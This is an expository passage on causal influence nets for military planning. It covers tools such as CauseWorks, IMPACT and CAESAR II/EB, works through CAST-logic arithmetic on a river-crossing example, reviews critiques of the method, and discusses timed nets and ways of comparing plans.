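The display uses a dashed outline to mark any factor or link that the documents don't support, so a commander can see at a glance how much of the model is the team's conjecture. The software will still run a model that is mostly conjecture, using default values where the team hasn't entered any.

A solid line may deserve less confidence than it seems to, because the programme's software estimates the strength of a link partly from how many times the documents assert it. If one news agency makes a mistake and fifty newspapers print the story, the link could look well supported unless the software recognises the copies. An adversary could also spread a false explanation on purpose. This count measures how widely people repeat a claim, but a planner needs to know how much the effect would change if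 someone altered the cause.

The developers tried CauseWorks about every six months in exercises lasting several days. Participants, including experienced planners and military students, worked on invented conflicts. After half a day of training, teams could build a model, develop a plan and brief their superiors within the usual three days. They could also change the plan during the briefing when a commander asked a question. CauseWorks was faster and easier to use than earlier tools, which had needed specialists.

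The exercises gave little evidence of whether the models were any good. An invented conflict has no true outcome to compare with the forecast, and the developers didn't run a formal comparison with teams using ordinary whiteboards. The people who helped build the system also helped survey its users. Some participants doubted that the software had matched events to the right factors, and Kapler and colleagues attributed this to the limits of automatic extraction. Experts who advised the developers said repeatedly that such models are never objectively correct, and that prompting the team to consider new factors mattered more than accuracy.

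Making models easier to build also makes them harder to check, because they grow larger. One model grew to about 1,000 factors and links. If a colleague spent a minute on each, the review would take nearly 17 hours, or about two-thirds of a three-day exercise with eight-hour days. Kapler and colleagues acknowledged that models this large might overwhelm people, but found that users liked them.

### TNO's IMPACT: people draw the links

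TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, has used causal diagrams to help people think about organised crime and the Covid-19 pandemic. *Making An Impact*, by Finlayson, Hoyle and colleagues, describes how TNO adapted these diagrams for military planners who try to change people's attitudes and behaviour. In the tool, called IMPACT, people draw the causal links while AI searches and analyses text.

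The intelligence staff first draw a map of the people and conditions that matter. The planners choose a desired effect from a NATO list, and the software suggests activities from a database, such as meeting a local leader or running an online campaign. The planners add an activity to the map and draw arrows from it. A green arrow means more of one thing leads to more of the other, a red arrow means more of one leads to less of the other, and a brighter line shows a stronger influence. The map is qualitative, so nobody has to supply a table of probabilities.

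IMPACT shows a percentage beside each suggested activity. The percentage measures how well the activity fits the planners' filters, such as how many weeks they have to prepare, but a hurried reader might mistake it for the chance of success.

An AI chatbot searches the intelligence documents, helps planners decide which information matters most, and can suggest activities they have overlooked. Other AI programs measure opinion in online messages, and planners can attach the results to a condition on the map to see whether that condition is changing.

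This leaves the causal judgements to people, but a chatbot that picks out the most important passages still influences what the staff put on the map. A checker who looks only at the arrows would miss that influence, so someone should also read a sample of the passages the chatbot left out.

Finlayson and colleagues described IMPACT as unfinished and expected to complete it before the end of 2025. They demonstrated it on an invented mission in which planners try to reduce support for a hostile country called Robia. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but a trial with planners would be needed to find out whether IMPACT helps them choose better activities.

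### Language models and forecasts written as prose

A language model can draft a causal diagram in seconds. An analyst gives it a statement such as "The Red commander withdraws his brigade" and asks for likely causes, then for the causes of those. As with a template, experts can then delete what's wrong and add what's missing, which is usually easier than starting from nothing.

The language model can also fill in the causal strengths and the notes that explain them, but a checker should review these more carefully. Language models sometimes invent sources, so a note that cites a report is useful only if someone opens the report and finds the claim in it. Agreement among five drafts is also weaker evidence than agreement among five experts, because language models learn from much the same texts and may repeat the same common mistake.

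Past crises are a poor test of these drafts. A language model asked about Kuwait in 1990 was almost certainly trained on accounts of what happened next, so a correct answer may just repeat those accounts. A fair test would use events from after its training ended, or compare its links with links drawn by experts who hadn't seen the model's.

Finlayson and colleagues left causal judgements to people partly because they thought AI's causal reasoning was still at an early stage and feared it would produce false results. Their paper draws on work up to about 2024, and language models have since become much better at reasoning. But even a model that reasons well can't predict what a particular commander will do if nobody has written down what he cares about.

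Armed forces are nevertheless bringing language models into planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI. It was meant to combine language models with simulations and AI agents, at first for the American commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Like DARPA's description of Causal Exploration, the announcement shows what the sponsors wanted. A test would be needed to show that such a system forecasts indirect effects well.

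Planners can also skip the diagram and ask a language model what would happen if they closed the river crossing. It will answer in a few fluent paragraphs. CauseWorks also produces prose, but it works from an existing causal model, as *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) explains. The program puts the model's most important results first and turns them into sentences within a set length. The summary may leave out an effect to save space, but the effect is still in the diagram, and a reader can go from a phrase in the text to the matching factor.

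Choudhry and colleagues paid people online to work out causes from diagrams with and without such a text, and interviewed five experts who used CauseWorks on climate data. They concluded that the text was a useful complement to the diagram.

Without the coloured arrows, a checker would lose an easy way to find and correct mistakes like one in the description of IMPACT. In the invented mission, the planners expect an online campaign to reduce the activity of a pro-Robian influencer, but they draw a green arrow, which in IMPACT means an increase. Anyone who knows what the colours mean can find this mistake in a few seconds, change the arrow to red and see how the results change.

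If a language model had made the same mistake in a long prose forecast, the checker would have had no arrow to examine. They could ask the model to explain its forecast, but the explanation might have little to do with how the model produced it. They could ask for a new forecast that assumes the campaign works, but other parts of the answer might change too, so they couldn't tell how much that assumption mattered. They would also have trouble noticing a missing cause, because prose can read smoothly even when it leaves out steps between the bridge and the surrender.

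Planners can avoid much of this by asking the language model for separate statements and links instead of a finished forecast. People then check each link against its source, and an ordinary program computes the forecast. This takes longer, and the forecast may still be wrong, but someone who disagrees can point to the link they dispute.

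## Computing direct and indirect effects

Once experts have supplied the causal strengths and baseline probabilities, the program computes the probability of each action's direct effects. It uses those results to compute the probabilities of the effects that follow, and continues until it reaches the effects the planner cares about. Wagenhals and Levis describe how an analyst tries out a plan by setting each action to 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if it doesn't.

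In an influence net, the calculation at each effect follows CAST ("causal strength") logic, which Chang and colleagues at George Mason University devised in 1994. The arithmetic for a small net can be done by hand, and this is worth doing at least once because part of the forecast comes from the arithmetic rather than from experts' beliefs.

### From causal strengths to a probability

CAST logic starts from one combination of causes, each either true or false. For each cause, the program takes the strength that the experts gave for its being true or for its being false, whichever applies. Positive strengths promote the effect and negative ones inhibit it. The program then ignores the signs, so *c* below is the size of a strength.

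1. Combine the promoting strengths: P = 1 - (1 - c₁)(1 - c₂)..., with one bracket for each.
2. Combine the inhibiting strengths in the same way to get N.
3. Find the net influence, I. If P is at least as large as N, then I = 1 - (1 - P)/(1 - N). Otherwise I = 1 - (1 - N)/(1 - P).
4. Adjust the baseline probability, b. If P is at least as large as N, the effect has probability b + (1 - b)I. Otherwise it has probability b(1 - I).

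*A Critique of Three Decision Support Techniques* (Warren, 2014) works through a case with four causes, three true and one false. One of the true causes promotes the effect with a strength of 0.9, and the other two inhibit it with strengths of 0.3 and 0.5. The absence of the false cause makes the effect more likely, with a strength of 0.3.

So P = 1 - 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.93, and N = 1 - 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Because the promoters are stronger, I = 1 - 0.07/0.35 = 0.8. With a baseline of 0.3, the effect has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.

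A promoting strength of 0.5 halves the gap between the baseline probability and certainty, and a strength of 0.75 halves it twice. An inhibiting strength of 0.5 cancels one halving. If inhibition outweighs promotion, the leftover halvings shrink the baseline towards zero.

Usually the program has only the probability that each cause will be true. It repeats the four steps for every combination of true and false causes, multiplies each answer by the probability of that combination, and adds up the results.

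### Closing a river crossing

Suppose a town council supports a group of rebels, and a planner wants the council to stop. Closing a nearby river crossing would cut the rebels' supplies, but the town's food comes over the same crossing. The planner could also send food aid.

| Effect | Baseline probability | Promoted by | Inhibited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel supplies fall | 0.2 | Closing the crossing (0.75) | |
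| Town food prices rise | 0.2 | Closing the crossing (0.5) | Food aid (-0.5) |
| The town council drops the rebels | 0.3 | Rebel supplies fall (0.5) | Town food prices rise (-0.6) |

To keep the sums short, all the strengths for false causes are 0, so a cause that doesn't happen has no influence.

In this net the supply fall and the price rise are direct effects of the closure, and the council's decision is a second-order effect.

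If the planner closes the crossing, the probability that rebel supplies fall is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8. Otherwise it stays at 0.2.

Food prices depend on both actions. With the closure alone, the probability of a rise is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With food aid alone, it is 0.2 × (1 - 0.5) = 0.1. With both, P and N are each 0.5, so I = 1 - 0.5/0.5 = 0 and the probability stays at the baseline of 0.2.

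The council's decision has two causes, so there are four combinations to work out:

| Rebel supplies fall | Food prices rise | Calculation | Council drops the rebels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | I = 1 - 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, then 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.65 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × (1 - 0.6) | 0.12 |
| No | No | Baseline only | 0.30 |

The program weights these four answers by how likely each combination is under a given plan. With the closure alone, supplies fall with probability 0.8 and prices rise with probability 0.6, so both happen with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The other weights follow in the same way. In the order of the table, the sums are:

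- No action: 0.04 × 0.24 + 0.16 × 0.65 + 0.16 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.32
- Food aid only: 0.02 × 0.24 + 0.18 × 0.65 + 0.08 × 0.12 + 0.72 × 0.30 = 0.35
- Closure only: 0.48 × 0.24 + 0.32 × 0.65 + 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.36
- Closure and food aid: 0.16 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.65 + 0.04 × 0.12 + 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.51

Closing the crossing achieves very little by itself. It is quite likely to cut the rebels' supplies, but the price rise cancels most of the benefit. Food aid alone achieves even less. Together they raise the probability by 0.18, about three times the sum of their separate effects, so a planner who scored actions one at a time would probably have rejected both.

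The effects along the two paths from the closure to the council also don't add up to the total effect. If the closure affected only the rebels' supplies, it would raise the council's probability by 0.18. If it affected only food prices, it would lower the probability by 0.09. The sum is a gain of 0.09, but the model gives 0.04. This is because, in the table of combinations, a price rise lowers the probability by 0.41 when the rebels' supplies have fallen and by only 0.18 when they haven't. Anyone who reports "the indirect effect through food prices" as a single number therefore has to say whether the rebels' supplies had fallen.

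Now suppose the experts never thought of food prices. The model then has one path, and closing the crossing gives 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.58. In this smaller model, doing nothing gives 0.37, so the closure appears to raise the probability by 0.21, almost six times the gain in the full model. Food aid has no link to the council there, so the planner would have no reason to send it. As in Rosen and Smith's Kuwait net, nothing in the smaller model shows that a link is missing.

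### When two effects share a cause

The weights above came from multiplying the probability of a supply fall by the probability of a price rise. This is correct only if the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. They are independent when the plan fixes whether the crossing closes, because nothing else in the net connects them.

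But suppose the planner orders an air strike on the crossing and gives it a 50% chance of closing it. Averaged over success and failure, supplies fall with probability 0.5 and prices rise with probability 0.4. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives

0.20 × 0.24 + 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.357.

The correct method is to treat success and failure separately. The council's probability is 0.3616 if the crossing closes and 0.3248 if it stays open, and the average of the two is 0.343.

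The shortcut of multiplying the separate probabilities gives the wrong answer because falling supplies and rising prices tend to occur together. Both are likely if the strike succeeds and unlikely if it fails. The planner hopes that supplies will fall without prices rising. The probability of that is 0.24, but the shortcut gives 0.30.

An error of 0.014 wouldn't change anyone's plan, but the error grows as the shared cause gets stronger. If the closure made both effects certain, and neither could happen without it, the shortcut would give 0.33 and the correct answer would be 0.27. Setting every action to 0 or 1 doesn't remove the problem from a larger net, because an uncertain effect in the middle can be the shared cause. For instance, a bad harvest might raise food prices, increase the number of rebels and empty the council's treasury.

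Rosen and Smith adopted the shortcut because they thought it probably wasn't feasible to calculate all the joint probabilities for a real problem. Warren objected that causes often share causes of their own, and said nobody can tell how large the error is because there is no true set of probabilities to compare with. That last claim seems too strong. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real council, but once CAST logic has filled in the tables, they determine an exact answer for the model, which can be found as in the river example. Ordinary software for Bayesian networks does this routinely. A large net can require a lot of computation, since ten uncertain shared causes produce 1,024 cases to treat separately. A staff that can't run the exact calculation on the whole net could still run it on the part around the decision that matters most.

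### How to combine causes that oppose each other

In his critique for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, Warren concluded that using CAST logic for defence decisions was not advisable. His main complaint was about what a causal strength means. The developers said that strengths are not probabilities, but an early paper described them as computationally equivalent to conditional probabilities. The first two steps of the rule treat them like probabilities, using a standard formula for the chance that at least one of several independent causes succeeds. The third step can be rewritten as (P - N)/(1 - N), which subtracts one unrelated quantity from another with no justification in probability theory. The fourth step combines the result with a baseline that is an actual probability.

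Warren had found an early explanation that a cause raises the probability of its effect by a fraction of the remaining gap to certainty, and he thought the developers might have dropped it. But the fourth step does work this way for a single promoting cause. A strength of 0.75 raises the probability of supplies from 0.2 to 0.8, which is three-quarters of the way to 1. So a strength has a fairly clear meaning when its cause acts alone or alongside others that push in the same direction. When causes oppose each other, as they usually do when a planner wants help, the meaning becomes doubtful.

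He proposed replacing the third step with P × (1 - N). Under this formula, a promoting cause brings about the effect unless an inhibiting cause blocks it. In his example, the net influence drops from 0.8 to 0.33, and the final probability drops from 0.86 to 0.53.

Maaskant and Druzdzel also looked for a better rule, and introduced the DeMorgan gate in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*. In a poster on the same work, they listed CAST among earlier attempts and judged that existing proposals did not combine influences in a way that was both sound and intuitive. In its simplest form, their gate lets an inhibitor block everything that might produce the effect, including the unnamed causes behind the baseline. This gives 0.33 for Warren's example.

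These rules make different claims about the world. Perhaps expensive food cancels out the council's reasons for dropping the rebels, as in CAST logic. Perhaps it only stops the council from acting on the supply shortage, as in Warren's rule, or perhaps it stops the council from acting for any reason. The experts in the river example gave a strength of -0.6 without saying which they meant, because nobody asked them. Here are the four plans under each rule, with the same strengths throughout:

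| Plan | CAST logic | Warren's rule | DeMorgan gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Food aid only | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Closure only | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Closure and food aid | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Closing the crossing and providing food aid together is the best option under all three methods. Once the planner has decided to close the crossing, adding food aid is worth 0.15 under CAST logic, 0.10 under the DeMorgan gate and 0.03 under Warren's rule. If providing the aid meant sending convoys along a dangerous road, that difference could determine whether the planner sent them.

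The comparison is slightly unfair to Warren, who wrote out his formula only for cases where the promoters are stronger. The table applies it to every case, which means an inhibitor can never push an effect below its baseline. Food aid alone, for example, can't make a price rise less likely. That looks like a worse fault than the one he was trying to correct.

Levis and his colleagues also found that the forecast depends on the rule used to combine causes. In one example, three causes each inhibit an effect with a strength of -0.33, and the effect's baseline probability is 0.5. CAST logic accumulates the three influences and gives a probability of 0.15, while a rule that counts only the strongest influence gives 0.335. They left the choice of rule to the expert, but most experts on a foreign government will have no opinion about it.

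CAST logic also handles strong opposing causes badly. Suppose an effect has a baseline probability of 0.5, one cause promotes it with strength 0.99, and another inhibits it with strength -0.999. The effect then has probability 0.05. If the experts had given the two sizes the other way round, it would have probability 0.95. The forecast depends on a difference of 0.009, and nobody can judge a cause's strength that finely. Wagenhals and Levis allowed strengths of exactly 1 and -1, but if an effect has one cause of each strength, the formula divides zero by zero. Teams can avoid most of these problems by keeping the size of each strength below about 0.9.

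One of Warren's objections, that CAST logic counts the baseline too many times, is mistaken. The baseline appears in the calculation for every combination of causes, but the program weights each combination by its probability, and those weights add up to 1, so the baseline counts once. When every net influence is promoting, his corrected formula gives exactly the same answer as the original.

### The revised theory

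Before Warren published his critique, the George Mason group had found a different fault in their own work. In a 2010 report, Levis acknowledged that earlier influence nets used prior probabilities inconsistently, "in violation of the Bayes Rule and the Theory of Total Probability." Warren cites only the papers of 1994 and 1996, so he never assessed the group's revision.

The rule of total probability requires the overall probability of an effect to equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. If an expert estimates that rebel supplies will fall with probability 0.8 if the crossing closes and 0.2 if it doesn't, and that closure is a 50% chance, then the overall probability that supplies fall must be 0.5. The expert's estimates are inconsistent if he also puts the overall probability at 0.2.

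The river net contains this contradiction if 0.2 is the overall probability that supplies fall, as the revised theory assumes, but not if it is the probability that they fall with the crossing open. Wagenhals and Levis defined the baseline as an estimate made "without regard to any influences", which an expert could easily read either way.

In the revised theory, the program can work out the baseline instead of asking for it. Take one promoting cause with prior probability *p*, a strength of *h* when true, and an inhibiting strength of size *g* when false. The baseline that satisfies the rule is

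b = ph / (ph + (1 - p)g).

If closing the crossing has a strength of 0.75 when true and -0.25 when false, and p is 0.5, then b = 0.375/(0.375 + 0.125) = 0.75. Supplies fall with probability 0.94 if the crossing closes and 0.56 if it stays open. The average of the two is 0.75, which satisfies the rule.

This makes the model consistent, but it also makes the forecast effect of closing the crossing depend on the prior probability of closure. If that prior is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the baseline falls to 0.25, and the probability that supplies fall *when the crossing is closed* drops from 0.94 to 0.81. The physical consequences of closing a crossing shouldn't depend on how likely the closure seemed beforehand. It's also hard to say what the prior probability of a planner's own action means, since the planner is using the model to decide whether to take it.

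Some influence nets need more information before analysts can use the new theory, although Levis and his colleagues wrote that it needs no more than the old nets contain and that analysts could reanalyse the group's existing models without changing them. In the river example, every strength for a false cause is 0. With g = 0, the formula gives a baseline of 1, so the rebels' supplies are certain to fall even if nobody touches the crossing. The experts would first have to say how much less likely an open crossing makes a fall in supplies.

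The other part of the revision deals with causes that interact. Experts can give an influence constant for each combination of true and false causes. The constant is 1 if that combination makes the effect certain, -1 if it rules the effect out, and 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged. Values in between work like the net influence, I, in CAST logic.

The council's causes have four joint states. For the state in which supplies fall and prices rise, CAST logic gives a net influence of -0.2. An expert who knows the town might disagree. If the expert thinks hungry residents would blame the rebels and demand that the council get rid of them, the constant might be 0.3. With the baseline still at 0.3, the council's probability in that state would rise from 0.24 to 0.51, and the forecast for closing the crossing alone would rise from 0.36 to 0.49. If the expert thinks residents would blame whoever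 closed the crossing and rally to the rebels, a constant of -0.9 would lower the forecast to 0.26, which is worse than doing nothing. The expert couldn't express either belief by setting a separate strength for each cause.

Stating the constants directly also avoids the argument about how to combine opposing strengths, because the experts do the combining themselves. But the number of judgements again doubles with each added cause. If the causes aren't independent, someone must also supply the probability of each joint state, which means up to 63 more numbers for six causes.

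In *On Extending Temporal Models in Timed Influence Networks*, Zaidi, Levis and Papantoni-Kazakos (2009) accepted that the number of values required brings back the problem that makes Bayesian networks so hard to fill in. They proposed asking for two strengths per cause, as before, and using a formula to calculate the constants for the joint states. CAST logic was one of the formulas they offered. A team that uses this approach gets the consistency check but combines opposing causes exactly as the old nets did, so Warren's complaint about the third step still applies.

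Levis and his colleagues compared the old and new methods on part of a net about an invented crisis in Indonesia, in which an armed rebel group holds territory with civilians inside it. They reported that the new method gave more accurate and consistent results. It may well have been more consistent, since they designed it to be, but they had no outcome to measure its accuracy against because the crisis never happened.

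*Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) proposes a compromise between separate strengths and a full table. It argues that the usual assumption, that each cause acts on the effect independently of the others, is too rigid to represent what experts believe about complex systems. Its method places intermediate mechanisms between the causes and the effect, so that interacting causes can share a mechanism. For example, if six causes formed three interacting pairs, the experts could consider four combinations for each pair, or 12 in all, and then choose a rule for joining the three results. For the council, they could pair food prices with rebel supplies and treat every other cause separately.

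## Timing the actions and comparing courses of action

An ordinary influence net gives one final probability for each effect under a plan, as if every action had already had all its consequences. In the river example, closing the crossing raises the probability that the town council drops the rebels from 0.32 to 0.36. But the town might run short of food within days, while the rebels could live off their stores for longer. A planner who needs the council's help next week has to know how the probability changes before it reaches its final value.

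### Adding delays and dates

A timed influence net gives each action a date and each link a delay, which is the time a change in the cause takes to reach the effect. Levis and his colleagues also put delays on the statements, to represent the time people need to process what they learn. If a message takes one day to reach a commander and he takes two more to decide, the link has a one-day delay and the statement about his decision has a two-day delay.

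The program still uses CAST logic to calculate each probability, but now repeats the calculation whenever an influence arrives. It starts with the probabilities before anyone has acted. When an action happens, the program waits for the delay on each outgoing link, then recomputes the probability of the statement at the other end using the latest values of all its causes. The new probability then passes along the next links, each with its own delay, until no changes are pending.

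The probability of an effect can therefore change several times after actions taken at the same time. *Course of Action Development and Evaluation* (Wagenhals and Levis, 2000) gives an example with two simultaneous actions. One of them influences the final effect directly, and both influence it through an intermediate statement. Because the delays differ, the program recomputes the final effect's probability after one, two and six units of time. A graph of these probabilities over time is called the effect's probability profile.

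### The river crossing, day by day

Suppose food prices react three days after the crossing closes, and the rebels' supplies react after ten. To keep the example short, the council responds at once to both. This is the profile if the planner closes the crossing and does nothing else:

| Days after the closure | Rebel supplies fall | Food prices rise | Council drops the rebels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
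| 3 to 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 10 onwards | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The council's probability on day 3 comes from the same four combinations of causes as before, with new weights:

0.12 × 0.24 + 0.08 × 0.65 + 0.48 × 0.12 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.23.

For a week, the council is less likely to drop the rebels than if the planner had left the crossing alone. The final value of 0.36 does not show this because it applies only after both influences have arrived. If the council votes on day 5, the planner should use 0.23.

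Food aid that takes effect on day 3 removes the dip. The probability of a price rise stays at 0.2, so the council's probability stays at 0.32 until day 10, when it rises to 0.51. If the aid takes effect on day 8 instead, the council's probability still ends at 0.51 but is 0.23 for five days. An untimed net gives the same result for both plans.

The planner can also work backwards from the profile to a schedule. Suppose food convoys need five days to affect prices. If *a* is the day they leave and *c* is the day the crossing closes, the planner needs *a* + 5 to be no later than *c* + 3, so the convoys must leave at least two days before the closure. Postponing both the closure and the convoys by the same number of days wouldn't remove the dip. Wagenhals and Levis use the same kind of subtraction to find a schedule for any feasible sequence of probabilities in a larger net.

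In a larger net, ten influences can arrive in more than 3.6 million different orders, though the delays rule some of them out. In one of Wagenhals and Levis's examples, three influences could produce eight combinations of arrived and missing influences, but the delays allow only six.

Comparing the remaining sequences by their probability at each step can mislead a planner, because the steps last for different lengths of time. Suppose one plan raises the probability of an effect from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8, and another raises it from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.8. The first looks better step by step, but it reaches 0.8 on day 30, while the second gets there on day 12.

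### What the profile leaves out

Wagenhals and Levis explain that the last value in a profile always equals the answer from the untimed net, whatever the order of the actions. This keeps the arithmetic consistent, but it is doubtful that people behave this way. In the model, a council whose town went hungry for a week behaves on day 10 exactly like one that never had a shortage. A real council might have signed an agreement with the rebels on day 6. Offering talks before an air strike also has the same final effect in the model as offering them afterwards, although an enemy may take the later offer as an insult or a sign of weakness.

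The profile's value of 0.23 is the probability that the statement is true during that week. It isn't a new chance each day, so a planner can't add it up over the days to find how likely the council is to drop the rebels at some point.

Experts also have to estimate the delays, which may affect the advice as much as the causal strengths do. Suppose the town has full granaries and the rebels live from day to day, so that supplies react after three days and prices after ten. The strengths and the first and last values stay the same, but the dip becomes a peak. The council's probability rises from 0.32 to 0.51 on day 3 and drops to 0.36 on day 10. The planner should now press the council for a decision during the week that the first version warned against. Someone can often check a delay, for example by asking a merchant how many days of grain the town has, whereas nobody can look up how strongly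 a price rise influences a council.

In these early nets, every delay is a fixed number. Zhu and Lei (2010) argued that constant delays may be unrealistic in many situations and proposed a version with random delays, which Wagenhals and Levis had also been working on. Suppose the rebels' supplies are equally likely to react after 5, 10 or 15 days. The council's probability, averaged over the three cases, is 0.23 from day 3, 0.28 from day 5, 0.32 from day 10 and 0.36 from day 15. The averaged curve reflects the uncertainty better, but it makes the dip look shallower. In one of the three cases, the council's probability stays at 0.23 for twelve days, so a planner should look at the separate cases as well as the average.

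### CAESAR II/EB in the Global war games

CAESAR II/EB, the George Mason program, produces these profiles by converting the influence net into a coloured Petri net, a kind of simulation in which tokens carry values, here probabilities, from one part of a diagram to another. Wagenhals and Levis divided the work into two stages. Intelligence analysts and subject experts first build the influence net and choose the actions. Operational planners then add the delays and try out different dates.

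One of their examples shows why they wanted the second stage. Red has invaded a neighbour, and a coalition wants Red to stop fighting and negotiate without using its weapons of mass destruction. In the untimed net, the best plan is to take all six available actions. In the timed version of that plan, the probability that Red uses the weapons falls, rises again and then settles at a very low value. The planner would look for other dates for the actions that make this temporary rise smaller.

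For the 2001 Global game, the planners organised the battle plan around six effects:

- Red decides against further aggression.
- Red's neighbours and the coalition's forces are secure from attack.
- Coalition forces and commercial shipping have safe, uninterrupted access to the region's waters.
- Red's forces leave a country called Brown.
- Red's forces leave a disputed territory.
- Red is unable to dominate the region by force.

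The staff broke each effect down into missions and each mission into tasks. In the influence nets, tasks became actions and missions became intermediate statements. The modelers then added statements about what Red believed, which the battle plan often left out.

They built four models during the months of planning before the game. For each effect, they usually tested first whether actions short of force would be enough. For the first effect, information operations alone raised the probability from 0.25 to only 0.48, while the full plan raised it to 0.87.

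In the timed analysis, the information operations worked slowly. With actions on days 3, 8 and 12, their influence began to build by day 12 but didn't reach full strength until day 25. A commander who wanted that influence in place before his ships arrived would therefore need to finish the operations nearly two weeks before their arrival.

All of these figures come from a model in a game about an invented enemy, and nobody has compared them with real outcomes. A team of players made Red's decisions, so the developers could have checked whether that team behaved as the model forecast, but they don't report doing so. Even a good match would only have shown that the modelers and the players had similar ideas about Red.

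During the game itself, the modelers joined a group of specialists whose job was to assess how Red might act and react. They built six smaller models to answer urgent questions, on a schedule that took five and a half hours:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 0800 | The group's leader describes the commander's urgent problems |
| 0900 | Modelers and experts turn a problem into questions and effects |
| 1100 | They build the influence net and test how it responds to changes |
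| 1200 | They write up the results |
| 1300 | They present the results to the group's leader |
| 1330 | If the leader approves, they post the results on the game's website |

Each planning model had taken three to five days to build and analyse, so the team saved time during the game by altering old models where it could. The profiles made before the game became less useful as the players departed from the plan, because the team didn't have enough people to also keep the planning models up to date with events.

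Wagenhals and Levis report that the answers generally came in time, but were unsure whether the right people used them. The players already had a great deal of information, and most operators didn't seek out the model's results. The advice that did reach decision-makers came directly from the group's leader. He had seen the modelers' presentations, so the models may have influenced his advice, but the paper gives no way to separate their influence from his own judgement and that of his specialists.

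The paper concludes that the two games verified the value of the approach. That conclusion is too strong, because the developers were evaluating their own tool and didn't compare its users with a staff working without it. After the 2000 game, they also recommended using the tool to help shape the 2001 scenario, which would familiarise players with the tool but make the game a poor test of it. Their account is more convincing where it counts against them, as when they admit that operators mostly ignored the results.

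### A later study that put less weight on the numbers

Twenty years later, George Mason researchers were still using timed influence nets but made more modest claims about them. Elder and Levis (2021), in *Information in Joint Operations*, studied how American forces could combine military activity with diplomacy and public messages when competing with China and Russia. They built one model of national strategy and a second for planners of particular operations. The second model dealt with three risks: that rivals would gain harmful influence over the United States and its partners, that other countries would trust those rivals more than the United States, and that competition would turn into war.

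The researchers then held four workshops with officers who plan bomber missions meant to deter rivals and reassure allies. There they used what they had learned from building the model, rather than running it to compare plans, and they wrote that this was its real value. They described such models as a way "to analyze (but not predict)" how actions affect an adversary's decisions.

The most practical discovery in the workshops was that planners could coordinate their flights with an embassy's messages by working through its defence attaché. This is weak evidence for the model, because the planners already had to contact embassies for permission to fly over the host countries, and they learned how attachés worked by asking retired ones.

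Elder and Levis advise reading a probability profile as a relative change in effectiveness, not a specific value. This is sensible, since nobody could justify distinguishing 0.48 from 0.50. But even the relative change depends on the model's delays. In the river example, swapping two delays turned a week of decline into a week of improvement. The researchers also warn that any measure of effectiveness from the model relies on the model representing the causes accurately.

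### Comparing plans without hiding the trade-offs

A plan usually has several effects the planner wants and several he doesn't. The easiest way to rank plans is to multiply each result by a weight and add everything up. In *Course of Action Scoring and Analysis*, Egan and Reaper (2007) describe a program that does this, which they developed at the contractor behind SIAM. It scores plans that a separate combat simulation has already run. They considered using Bayesian networks but decided against it, partly because they doubted people could develop an intuition for how such a network produced its score.

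The program compares each simulated result with a desired range. A result inside the range scores 1. For a result outside it, the program subtracts the size of the miss divided by the width of the range, so a miss of 5 scores 0.75 if the range is 20 wide and 0.5 if it is 10 wide. The program then combines these scores into one for each mission, with 70 percent of the weight on effectiveness and 25 percent on timeliness, and keeps combining scores level by level until the whole plan has a single score.

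Egan and Reaper noticed that a plan could score well on its parts and still fail. For instance, every mission against an enemy radar might go as intended, and the radar might still be working. They added conditions that raise or lower a score depending on whether the intended effect occurred, but these help only if someone thinks of them beforehand.

Egan and Reaper displayed a plan's cost alongside its score instead of including it, so that a mediocre plan couldn't rise in the ranking just because its cost was low. This helped in their trial of three plans for stopping an enemy from making and using weapons of mass destruction, which scored fairly close together. The highest-scoring plan lost several B-52 bombers, while the lowest-scoring plan lost no aircraft, and they thought a planner might well choose the latter. They admitted that its recorded cost of zero was unrealistic, because the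 prototype didn't count things like fuel and ordinary bombs.

The same argument applies to unwanted effects, some of which their program includes in the score. Damage to a power plant that serves only a hospital lowers a plan's score, and aircraft landing on time raises it. In a weighted total, on-time landings can partly offset the damage, and a commander who sees only the total won't see that they have.

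A table with one column for each important effect avoids this. Suppose the planner in the river example also worries that rebels will attack the food convoys. Early convoys leave two days before the closure, without an escort, and experts put the probability of an attack at 0.3. Late convoys leave on day 3 with an escort, which reduces the probability to 0.1.

| Plan | Council drops the rebels: final value | Council drops the rebels: lowest value | Food prices rise: highest value | Rebels attack a convoy |
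|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Closure only | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Closure, early convoys | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Closure, late convoys | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The planner can discard some plans without weighing one effect against another. Escorted convoys leaving on day 6 would be no safer than those leaving on day 3, and the town would wait longer for food, so the planner can drop them. The commander can also set limits, such as refusing any plan with a probability above 0.5 that food prices rise, even for a few days. That limit rules out the late convoys and the closure on its own.

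Sometimes the planner wants two results together, such as the council dropping the rebels without a rise in food prices. These results aren't independent, so the program has to add up the probabilities of the combinations in which both happen. Once all the influences have arrived, the probability of both is 0.23 for the closure alone and 0.46 with food aid, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities would give 0.14 and 0.41.

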